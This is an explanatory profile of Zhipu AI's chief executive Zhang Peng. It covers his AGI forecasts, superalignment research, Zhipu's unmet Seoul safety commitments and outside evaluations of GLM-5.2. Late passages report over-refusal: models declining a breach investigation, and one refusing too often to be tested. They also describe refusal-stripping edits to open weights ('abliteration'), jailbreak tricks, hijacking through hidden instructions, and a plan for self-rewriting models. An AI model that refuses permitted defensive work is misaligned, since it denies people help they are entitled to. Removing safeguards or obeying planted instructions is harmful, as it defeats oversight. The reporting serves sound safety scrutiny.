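# Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI on AGI, Superalignment and Safety Commitments

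## Who Zhang Peng is and what Zhipu builds

Zhang Peng (张鹏) is chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. His statements about the future of AI matter because he runs one of China's leading model developers, and because he and his company have signed more international documents on AI safety than most of their peers. He also has a large say in whether Zhipu follows those documents.

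Zhipu, which operates as Z.ai outside China, grew out of a university laboratory and sells mostly to businesses and software developers. US officials allege that it has military ties, which Zhipu denies.

A few terms recur in almost everything Zhang says on the subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) is a system that exceeds people across most of them. Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions and values its developers intend it to have. A model that refuses to write malicious software but still answers a student's questions about computer security is, in that respect, well aligned. Alignment is harder when the system is more capable than the people checking its work. Researchers call that case superalignment, and Zhang has spoken about it publicly. None of these definitions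 is official, and people often mean quite different things by AGI, even within the same company.

### Zhang and Tang Jie

Zhang enrolled at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1998, took his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science there and finished a doctorate in 2018, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026). In 2019 he co-founded Zhipu out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group with Wang Shaolan and others, and has been chief executive since.

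The group's best-known member is Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua professor who is now Zhipu's chief scientist and whom the press usually calls its founder. Tang described the spin-off in a conference talk on 10 January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In 2019 the laboratory was well regarded internationally for its work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked entries. It dropped that work and moved everyone to large models.

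Tang's formal position is weaker than the title of founder suggests. Knowledge Atlas Technology, the legal entity behind Zhipu, named its nine directors and proposed directors in a Hong Kong filing of 19 December 2025. Liu Debing was chairman and Zhang an executive director, but Tang was not on the list. The company's *Super Quote* page on the stock-data service etnet gives Zhang's post after the listing as chief executive and general manager. So Zhang is responsible for running the company, while Tang has scientific authority and a very large audience.

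Reporters often treat Tang's online comments as official Zhipu statements. When Zhipu launched a new model in August 2026, 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, introduced it as the "epic-plus" model Tang had promised, a phrase Tang had used in reply to a stranger in a comment thread. A more significant example is the letter Tang sent to Zhipu's staff on 11 July 2026, which the technology outlet 36Kr published in full as *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (36氪, 2026). Writing as "we" throughout, Tang announced a two-year plan to put research ahead of quick commercial returns, with safety as one of its four main lines of work. Tang promised resources on the scale of ten billion (presumably yuan) for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. Tang also wrote that work on superintelligence and superalignment must advance together.

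That letter is good evidence of what Tang, the chief scientist, wants Zhipu to do about safety, but it is no evidence of what Zhang thinks. Tang also uses an unusually demanding definition of AGI. He defines it as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. By the ordinary definition, such a system would be well past AGI and into superintelligence. Yet in the January talk, Tang had described superintelligence more modestly, as something that might exceed human abilities "in certain areas". A date for AGI from anyone at Zhipu is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who gave it and how they defined AGI.

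### From GLM-130B to GLM-5.4

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Zhipu began releasing GLM models in March 2021. Zhipu first became well known for GLM-130B, a 2022 model with 130 billion parameters, the adjustable values that are set in training and determine what a model produces. GLM-130B came out a few months before ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Tang's letter places this work a full year and a half before ChatGPT's worldwide success, which can be true at most of the decision to build the model.

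For the next few years Zhipu was a leader in a crowded and rather small market. The broker uSMART, summarizing the company's prospectus, reported that Zhipu ranked first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of general-purpose large models and second among all Chinese developers of these models, with a market share of 6.6%.

A change of direction in 2025 brought Zhipu international attention. According to 36Kr's introduction to the Tang letter, the company began shifting its resources early that year toward models that write software. Tang reasoned that DeepSeek's R1 model had more or less settled how to build a good chatbot, and that the next contest would be over coding and reasoning. GLM-4.5, released on 28 July 2025, combined those two skills with the ability to act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

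Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It raised $558 million and was the first of China's "AI tigers", its leading model start-ups, to go public, according to TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026). CAISI put Zhipu's market value at $7 billion on listing and about $65 billion in mid-July. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so investors are paying mainly for what it might build later. In September, Zhipu raised around $5 billion more, which TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) tied to its next generation of models.

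Zhipu's GLM-5 series began in February 2026. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion for GLM-4.5, but uses only 40 billion at a time, according to its description page, *GLM-5*. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives it a score of 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, up from 42 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. That score made it the leader among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. GLM-5.1 followed in the spring and GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

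Zhipu rates its models closer to the American frontier than CAISI does. In February Zhipu's researchers rated GLM-5 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In July CAISI ran its own tests and found that GLM-5.2, a later and stronger model, was comparable to GPT-5.2. On programming, Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on the questions. CAISI still concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. By CAISI's figures, Zhipu was then about half a year behind the leading American laboratories, close enough for its safety practices to matter well beyond China.

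Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August with essentially the same underlying model. Its gains came from longer training on practical tasks after the initial training on text, and many of them were in cybersecurity. By then, Zhipu and more than ten outside security teams had used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and had begun reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases.

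Zhipu's newest model as of early December 2026 is GLM-5.4. It can read images and process up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and Zhipu opened it to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). An ordinary model of this type passes the input through each layer of its network once. GLM-5.4 passes it through one group of layers several times, which gives the effect of a deeper network without adding parameters. Other companies' software has been able to call the model since 2 December, at the same price as its predecessor, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). China's national supercomputing network added it a day later, and 赵 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*, still described it as Zhipu's flagship. Zhipu's management expects to release GLM-5.5 in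 December, with about three trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the current base model has, as 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

### What Zhipu gives up when it releases weights

Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its models. It released GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Tang defends the practice as a safety measure as well as a commercial one, arguing in the July letter that real security comes from many people building, sharing and supervising in the open.

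This argument has some merit, because outsiders can study an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow, as CAISI did. But the developer loses control over how the model is used. When a customer uses a model on Zhipu's own servers, the company can keep records, filter out dangerous questions, close an abuser's account, or replace a faulty model overnight. CAISI instead downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on its own machines. Zhipu could not see what CAISI asked or stop it. A criminal group with enough computing power could do the same.

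The remaining protection is whatever training has built into the model, mainly its tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can remove that too. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique that edits the parameters to remove refusals. CAISI did not use it on GLM-5.2, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Zhipu also cannot recall a model if someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after release, because the copies are already on other people's machines.

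A stricter licence does little about this. Zhipu offers the weights of GLM-5.3 for download under its own terms, which the model's Hugging Face page lists in place of the MIT licence. Such terms may give Zhipu grounds to sue someone who misuses the model, but they do not stop a downloaded copy from running.

Zhipu is releasing GLM-5.4 in stages. Its announcement, carried by the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), opened the model to subscribers first and promised wider access through Zhipu's servers once a safety assessment was complete. That access came nine days later. Zhipu says it will release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening", as quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). This order is sensible because publishing the weights is the one step Zhipu cannot reverse. It is less clear how much the hardening will achieve, since anyone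 who can edit the weights can try to undo it.

### Three kinds of evidence

The public record of Zhang's views on these subjects consists of interviews and talks, pledges Zhipu has signed as a company, and statements Zhang has signed personally. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, and for different purposes.

Interviews are the best guide to how Zhang thinks, because he has to explain himself and sometimes faces questions he did not choose. They are poor evidence of what Zhipu will do, since nobody can hold a chief executive to a remark on a podcast. Since January 2026 Zhang has also been speaking as the head of a listed company, with shareholders among his listeners. TIME's August 2026 profile features his remark that reaching AGI is a marathon, which readers could easily take for a comment on that summer's models. He made it on a Chinese podcast recorded before the listing.

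Company pledges are easier to check. The main one is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu and 15 other companies made in May 2024 around a summit in Seoul. Such a pledge lists things the company will do, some of them in public, so outsiders can look for the results. Because the company made the pledge, it would still apply under a new chief executive. But it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

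Zhang has also signed two international statements in his own name. Other people helped write them, so his signature shows that he was willing to be seen supporting each text as a whole, not that every phrase is his. The signatures do not commit Zhipu, whose board has a different chairman and did not sign, and they create no duty that anyone could later check. They are still a reasonable sign of personal conviction, because a chief executive can decline such an invitation without consequence and most of Zhang's competitors have not signed.

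## What Zhang has said about AGI and superalignment

Zhang says AGI has been Zhipu's goal since its first day, but he has rarely said when he expects anyone to reach it. He has spoken about superalignment even less, and much of what the press has attributed to Zhipu on that subject comes from Tang Jie.

### Pace but no dates, 2024 and 2025

The Chinese technology press of 2023 and 2024 seems to contain no forecast from Zhang of when AGI will arrive, though he did talk about the pace and direction of progress. In January 2024, a 中国电子报 headline reported his view that large models would keep advancing as fast as before (*智谱AI CEO张鹏：大模型技术演进速度不会下降*, 2024). At a World Artificial Intelligence Conference panel on 4 July 2024, he expected the next breakthrough to come from multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text, according to Wallstreetcn's *The commercial logic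 of "price war" for large models is not normal* (2024).

He went further in an interview with the newspaper Global Times on 28 July 2025, the day Zhipu released GLM-4.5. 刘 and 胡 report in *科技观察:智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* that he said developers were still exploring the upper limit of AGI and could not know in advance how much the search would cost. He did not consider any existing model truly general. Some were good at programming and others at mathematics or reasoning, but none was best at everything. He thought the next step was a single model with all of these abilities, like a student who gets top marks in every subject.

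### Superintelligence by 2030

Two months later, Zhang applied the same idea of uneven ability to superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade, and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank had earlier suggested 2035. On 30 September 2025, as Zhipu released GLM-4.6, Zhang said the concept was too vague to put a date on, Reuters reported. He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects" while "still falling far short in many areas".

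The Reuters story opens with the claim that superintelligence "may be available by 2030", but Free Malaysia Today ran it under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). The headline is closer to what Zhang meant, because a system that beats people at a few things and trails them badly at many others is not superintelligence in the usual sense. But he gave no probability, so even "unlikely" is an interpretation.

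In a podcast interview with Zhang Xiaojun before Zhipu's January 2026 listing, Zhang Peng called AGI a marathon and said he had never believed it would be easy or quick. Asked whether he would rather run a company that achieves AGI or one that just makes a lot of profit, he chose AGI. TIME quotes him as saying he "wouldn't even have to think about it". That answer was easy to give because the choice was hypothetical, although Tang's letter of July 2026 did put research ahead of quick returns for the next two years.

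### The Xueqiu interview

Zhang gives his fullest account of AGI in an interview with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investors' site Xueqiu. Geopolitechs published it in English as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. The English version is undated, but Zhang mentions foreign users flocking to a Chinese social network "last year", presumably the TikTok users who joined Xiaohongshu in January 2025. That would put the conversation in 2026.

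Fang asked whether computing power, data or algorithms were holding AI back. Zhang replied that the answer keeps changing. At first people thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI. Then models grew so large that developers worried about running out of training text. Once that problem looked manageable, they worried about a shortage of chips, and as chip supply improved, they turned back to algorithms. Critics now point out that models lose old skills when they learn new ones, and some expect a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

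This is a decent reason for not giving a date, because a forecast based on, say, chip supply will be wrong if the next obstacle is something else. But it doesn't suggest that AGI will come late, since by Zhang's account each obstacle so far has eased.

Zhang Peng said that AGI has no authoritative definition, but that with a sensible one "in all likelihood it can be achieved", and the open question is how long that will take. He offered one common definition, that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. He added that Zhipu has its own definition, and later described five levels that the company had once used. These differ from the five that Zhang Fan, then Zhipu's chief operating officer, presented at a conference in December 2024, as reported by 量子位 (2024).

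| Level | Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Zhang Peng, Xueqiu interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Learning and compressing knowledge |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Reasoning |
| 3 | Using tools | Self-learning |
| 4 | Self-learning | Rudimentary consciousness |
| 5 | Surpassing humans, able to investigate ultimate questions | Full consciousness |

Zhang Peng placed current models around the middle of the self-learning level. He thinks the two levels above it separate people from machines, because people are aware of themselves and AI "obviously cannot do that yet".

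His ladder fits poorly with the average-human definition. A system could match people at every task anyone can set without being conscious, and it would then be AGI by the definition but only at level 3 of the ladder. It is also unclear how Zhipu would check whether a model had reached level 4, since there is no agreed test for consciousness.

### How the 2030 forecast has fared

Zhang's prediction that AI would surpass people in some respects was already true when he made it. In the Xueqiu interview, he discusses the computers that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016. A fairer reading is that he meant serious intellectual work, but AI had begun to surpass people at that too.

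In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In September, shortly before Zhang spoke, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team. But contest problems are short and have answers that judges can check, unlike much paid work.

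It is much harder to say whether AI is "still falling far short in many areas". One useful measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the measure about a month after Zhang spoke, reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result fits the second half of Zhang's forecast, but it predates every model in Zhipu's GLM-5 series and is a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in 2030.

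Zhang did not name the areas he had in mind or say how large a gap would count as far short. In 2030, people could therefore defend the forecast by citing tasks AI still does badly or dispute it by citing tasks AI has mastered. The forecast could be scored if it specified a test and a number, for example that the best model will still fail half of the index's projects at the end of 2030.

### OpenAI's superalignment team and the ICLR keynote

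Developers align today's chatbots largely by having people compare answers and pick the better one. This works only while people can tell which answer is better. People who cannot follow a long proof or a huge program cannot grade it reliably, and a model trained on such grades may learn to produce work that merely looks right.

OpenAI popularized the word "superalignment" in July 2023, when it set up a team of that name to work on this problem, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system was aligned, and then have it do much of the remaining work.

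In December 2023 the team published an experiment that used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels, including mistaken ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With a modified training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than the weak model but well below GPT-4's full ability.

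The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike accused OpenAI's leaders of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

A Chinese press article from that month, reposted by the business site 扬帆出海, reported these departures and said that Zhipu had started a plan similar to OpenAI's. Zhipu hoped to have machines learn and judge for themselves, and so learn what is safe. According to the article, Zhipu had described the plan in a keynote at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The article does not name the speaker, but it quotes Zhang on the Seoul pledges a few lines earlier, so a reader could easily assume that he gave the talk.

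Tang gave the talk *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (Tang, 2024), which ICLR scheduled for 9 May 2024. The conference's page lists no other speaker. The only good reason to credit the plan to Zhang is that he was running the company at the time.

Superalignment appears on only one of Tang's 66 slides, which is about GLM-4.5 and later models and gives no team, budget or method for the plan. Tang may have described the plan aloud. Another slide, on a project called GLM-zero, lists self-instruction, self-reflection and self-criticism as part of a design for better thinking. Although these terms suggest machines that learn and judge for themselves, nothing on the slide concerns safety.

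The 2024 article also said that GLM-4.5 should be built on superintelligence and superalignment technology. When the model was released in July 2025, the Global Times interview with Zhang covered coding, open release and competition with the United States, but not superalignment. The interview gives no sign that the plan shaped the model, though a single interview is weak evidence.

### Self-Contrast

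Besides the keynote, the same article cited one piece of technical work, a method called Self-Contrast that researchers from Zhipu and Tsinghua had recently published. Alignment training usually needs pairs of answers to the same question, one that people prefer and one that they reject, and collecting those preferences is expensive. Self-Contrast makes the pairs without asking anyone to compare answers.

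The researchers start with questions that each have one good reference answer, and have the model write many answers to each question. A separate program, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, measures how similar each of the model's answers is to the reference. The researchers keep the dissimilar ones as rejected answers. They then use a standard technique called direct preference optimization to train the model to make the reference answer more likely and the rejected answers less likely.

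On three datasets, Self-Contrast clearly beat both training on the reference answers alone and standard preference optimization. Results kept improving as the researchers added more rejected answers. The method is therefore a useful way to save money on human judgments, and in a limited sense the model does supply its own training material.

But the method does not show how to supervise a system stronger than its teachers, because it relies on the reference answers being better than the model's own. If a model found a better proof than the reference proof by a completely different route, the similarity filter would probably mark it as a bad answer, and training would push the model away from it. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 at least tested supervision by a weaker teacher, which Self-Contrast was not designed for.

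Tang stayed interested in the problem and co-wrote *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) with four others, on how to keep superhuman models safe, reliable and aligned with human values. It is weak evidence of a superalignment programme at Zhipu, because it is a position paper and Tang signed it as a member of the Tsinghua laboratory.

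### Zhang's talk in Changsha

Zhang discussed superalignment on 9 November 2026, at a forum on culture and technology in Changsha. 王, 何 and colleagues (2026), in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*, reported that the title of his talk described a path from "usable" to "trustworthy" models on self-reliant computing power. Much of this trust concerned hardware. Zhang stressed that Zhipu had designed its own technology and now trains and runs models entirely on large clusters of Chinese chips.

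He also set out four tasks on the road to AGI:

- Long-horizon work covers open-ended jobs, such as developing software, that take a long time and many collaborators and may have no standard answer.
- Autonomous agent systems are groups of AI agents that divide up work as employees do.
- Full self-training means that AI keeps improving itself, with computing power as the "fuel" for its evolution.
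- Safety governance means advancing superintelligence and superalignment in step, and writing ethics, laws and regulations into the model's value function.

The list comes from Tang's letter of 11 July 2026, which has the same four items in the same order and the identical Chinese phrase about turning computing power into fuel. The talk therefore shows that Zhang is willing to present Tang's programme in public as the way to AGI. It is weaker evidence of Zhang's own thinking about safety.

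Tang's version, as 36氪 published it, is more ambitious. Tang wants agents that can break down a goal such as designing a new cancer drug into thousands of smaller tasks, and societies of agents that debate and review one another's code. For self-training, Tang would let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it, so that the speed of human engineers no longer limits progress. Tang says safety needs the most emphasis. In the letter, Tang rejects safety patches added from outside and proposes making ethics, social norms and national law the axioms of the model's value function.

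A value function, in the technical sense, estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation onward. In chess, it could be the chance of winning from a given position, and a program would choose moves that raise that chance. Nobody has an equally clear score for obeying the law or behaving ethically. Zhang and Tang may be using the term loosely to mean whatever goals a model acquires in training. But neither has explained how Zhipu would turn a statute into a training signal, what a model should do when law and ethics conflict, or whose law should apply when people in other countries download the model.

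Mechanistic interpretability, the other part of Tang's safety plan, is at least an established field. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, trace how those patterns combine to produce an answer, and strengthen or suppress one to see whether the answer changes as expected. This could help with superalignment because it offers a way to check a model without judging its answers. If the methods worked well enough, a supervisor might catch a model deceiving people even when its work looked flawless. Zhang described the difficulty in the Xueqiu interview, saying that developers can copy a successful black box but cannot fully take it apart and explain why it works. The report of his Changsha talk does not mention interpretability.

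Tang promised resources on the scale of ten billion, which would be enormous for this kind of research and, if the unit is yuan, more than ten times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Zhipu may well have the money. It had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before the letter and said it would spend the proceeds by the end of 2027, as 字母榜 pointed out in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). But Tang gave no currency or yearly budget, and "resources" could include computing time as well as cash. The safety part of the letter also contains no tests, risk thresholds or deadlines.

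The largest gap is in the promise that superintelligence and superalignment will advance together. Capability research is moving fast, and full self-training is meant to make it faster, even though Zhang has signed a statement that draws a red line at AI improving itself without human approval. Keeping alignment on pace would sometimes mean holding back a more capable model until safety research caught up. Neither Zhang nor Tang has said that Zhipu would do this, who would decide, or what evidence would be enough to stop.

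## The Seoul Commitments and what Zhipu has published since

Zhipu made its most specific safety promises on 21 May 2024, when it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the UK and South Korea's summit in Seoul. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it tests for and what it does about them. Zhipu does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, almost 22 months after the deadline.

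### What the companies promised

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has three intended outcomes and eight duties. Five of the duties concern managing risk:

- Companies assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They take account of foreseeable misuse and of how well their safeguards work.
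- They set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, and give specific examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
- They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
- They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy it at all.
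- They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Under the second outcome, accountability, companies give named roles and enough resources to the people responsible. Under the third, transparency, they publish how they are carrying out the commitments and explain what part outsiders play in checking them. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their own government.

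The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping people recognize AI-generated images and sound.

The commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It is more natural to assume that each company meant its own best models than to read this literally. A literal reading could excuse Zhipu, since CAISI put GLM-5.2 about half a year behind the leading American models, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for GLM-5.3. But it would also make Zhipu's signature pointless and excuse most of the other signatories.

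### Zhang's statement and the coverage in China

Zhang called it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures" so that AI follows human values and ethical standards. His statement appears in the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

Zhang promised to prioritize safety, and alignment in particular. He left out everything an outsider could later check, including the thresholds, the framework and the promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. He was also talking about AGI, whereas the commitments applied to models the companies were already building.

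Zhang did not mention a safety framework at Zhipu. Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI looked forward to discussing his company's framework in France, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to one that OpenAI had adopted the year before. It would be wrong to read much into the omission, since Zhang's statement was a press-release quotation and the one from the head of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was just as general.

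The Chinese press article that described Zhipu's superalignment plan also covered the signing. It called the day a major moment in the history of AI and listed Zhipu beside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It summarized the commitments as accountable governance, an explanation of how companies measure risk, and clear processes for reducing it. It left out the Paris deadline, which was nine months away, and the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds. It included only the line about responsibility from Zhang's statement.

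### Other Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported, so the common description of Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory is out of date. Zhipu still deserves some credit for going first. The organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but none signed in time, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

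China got its own version of the Seoul Commitments in December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). An industry alliance led the effort, and a think tank under China's industry ministry announced it. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not made such promises before, which implies that the other one was Zhipu.

The two texts overlap heavily, sometimes in identical language. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which is relevant to Zhipu because it gives away its weights. But the Seoul text focuses on thresholds and what a company does when it reaches one. Singer suggests that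 China may have found such red lines too restrictive while it was trying to encourage its AI industry.

The domestic pledge may still matter more in Beijing. It has a ministry's implicit backing, and Singer notes that earlier work by the same alliance contributed to Chinese regulation.

### Zhipu's record on the eight duties

The fullest outside review of Zhipu's safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine AI developers and records that Zhipu has no published safety framework. Mistral, a French developer that was also among the first 16 signatories, has not published one either. The other five Seoul signatories in the index (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have.

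The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and no Zhipu framework seems to have appeared since. Zhipu has therefore not publicly set thresholds, explained how it will stay below them, or said what it will do if it reaches one, as it committed to do. It may have internal rules on all of these, but unpublished rules don't fulfill the signatories' promise to demonstrate their compliance by publishing a framework.

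On risk assessment, the index covers tests of dangerous abilities, independent review and outside testing before release, and its reviewers found little or nothing from Zhipu to assess. CAISI noted that when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 later in June, it published no benchmark results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

The reviewers gave Zhipu a little credit on investment for having a dedicated safety team. Tang promised ten billion for interpretability after they had finished, but so far the money has only been promised.

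The reviewers found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel, though they knew of no retaliation against whistleblowers. They credited Zhipu with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting threats from models it uses internally.

Transparency is Zhipu's strongest area. It was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's 2026 survey, whose 35 questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, and xAI did not reply. The institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. Answering a survey is much less than the Seoul text requires, but it shows some willingness to take questions from outsiders.

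### The grades and the charge of passivity

Zhipu received an F in the July 2025 edition of the index, a D in December 2025 and a D- in July 2026. Its latest score of 0.88 out of 4.3 placed it fifth of nine, ahead of Alibaba Cloud on 0.87.

| Domain, July 2026 | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | F | B- |
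| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and added the survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best against fixed standards, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

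The fall from D to D- is weak evidence that Zhipu became less careful. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since December, and a grade could drop that much if a few experts changed their minds. The low grades for risk assessment and governance are more informative because they reflect how little Zhipu has published. Even the D- for safety frameworks is slightly generous, since the reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments.

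The panel criticizes Zhipu most sharply for leaving safety to the government. The institute says that deferring entirely to official guidance on highly advanced AI amounts to "complete passivity". It makes the same criticism of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

One reasonable reply is that Chinese companies work under rules that a regulator can enforce, unlike a voluntary pledge. Since August 2023, companies offering influential chatbots to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content, which overlaps with one of the good practices in the Seoul text. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western practices.

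But Zhipu can obey these rules without disclosing what level of hacking or biological ability would make it refuse to release a model. Under the Seoul text, companies are invited to consult their governments about thresholds but remain responsible for setting them, a responsibility Zhipu accepted when it signed.

Several Western signatories have published frameworks and then weakened them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. Anthropic, for example, replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Seoul Commitments let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, but the promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition.

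These retreats make Zhipu's failure look less unusual. They also show why publication matters. Critics could compare Anthropic's old wording with the new, but nobody outside Zhipu would know if it relaxed an internal rule.

### GLM-5.2, released without a published threshold

Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, 16 months after its framework was due. CAISI found the model about as capable at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar result on narrow cyber tasks.

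CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. It resisted every publicly available attack that tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in material such as emails and documents.

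The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a model slightly behind the best can be more dangerous if it has weaker safeguards.

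CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. The two groups probably got different results because they used different tasks, and a model that refuses an obvious criminal may still help someone who presents the same work as routine security testing.

Refusing more requests can hinder defenders, who also need to build attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

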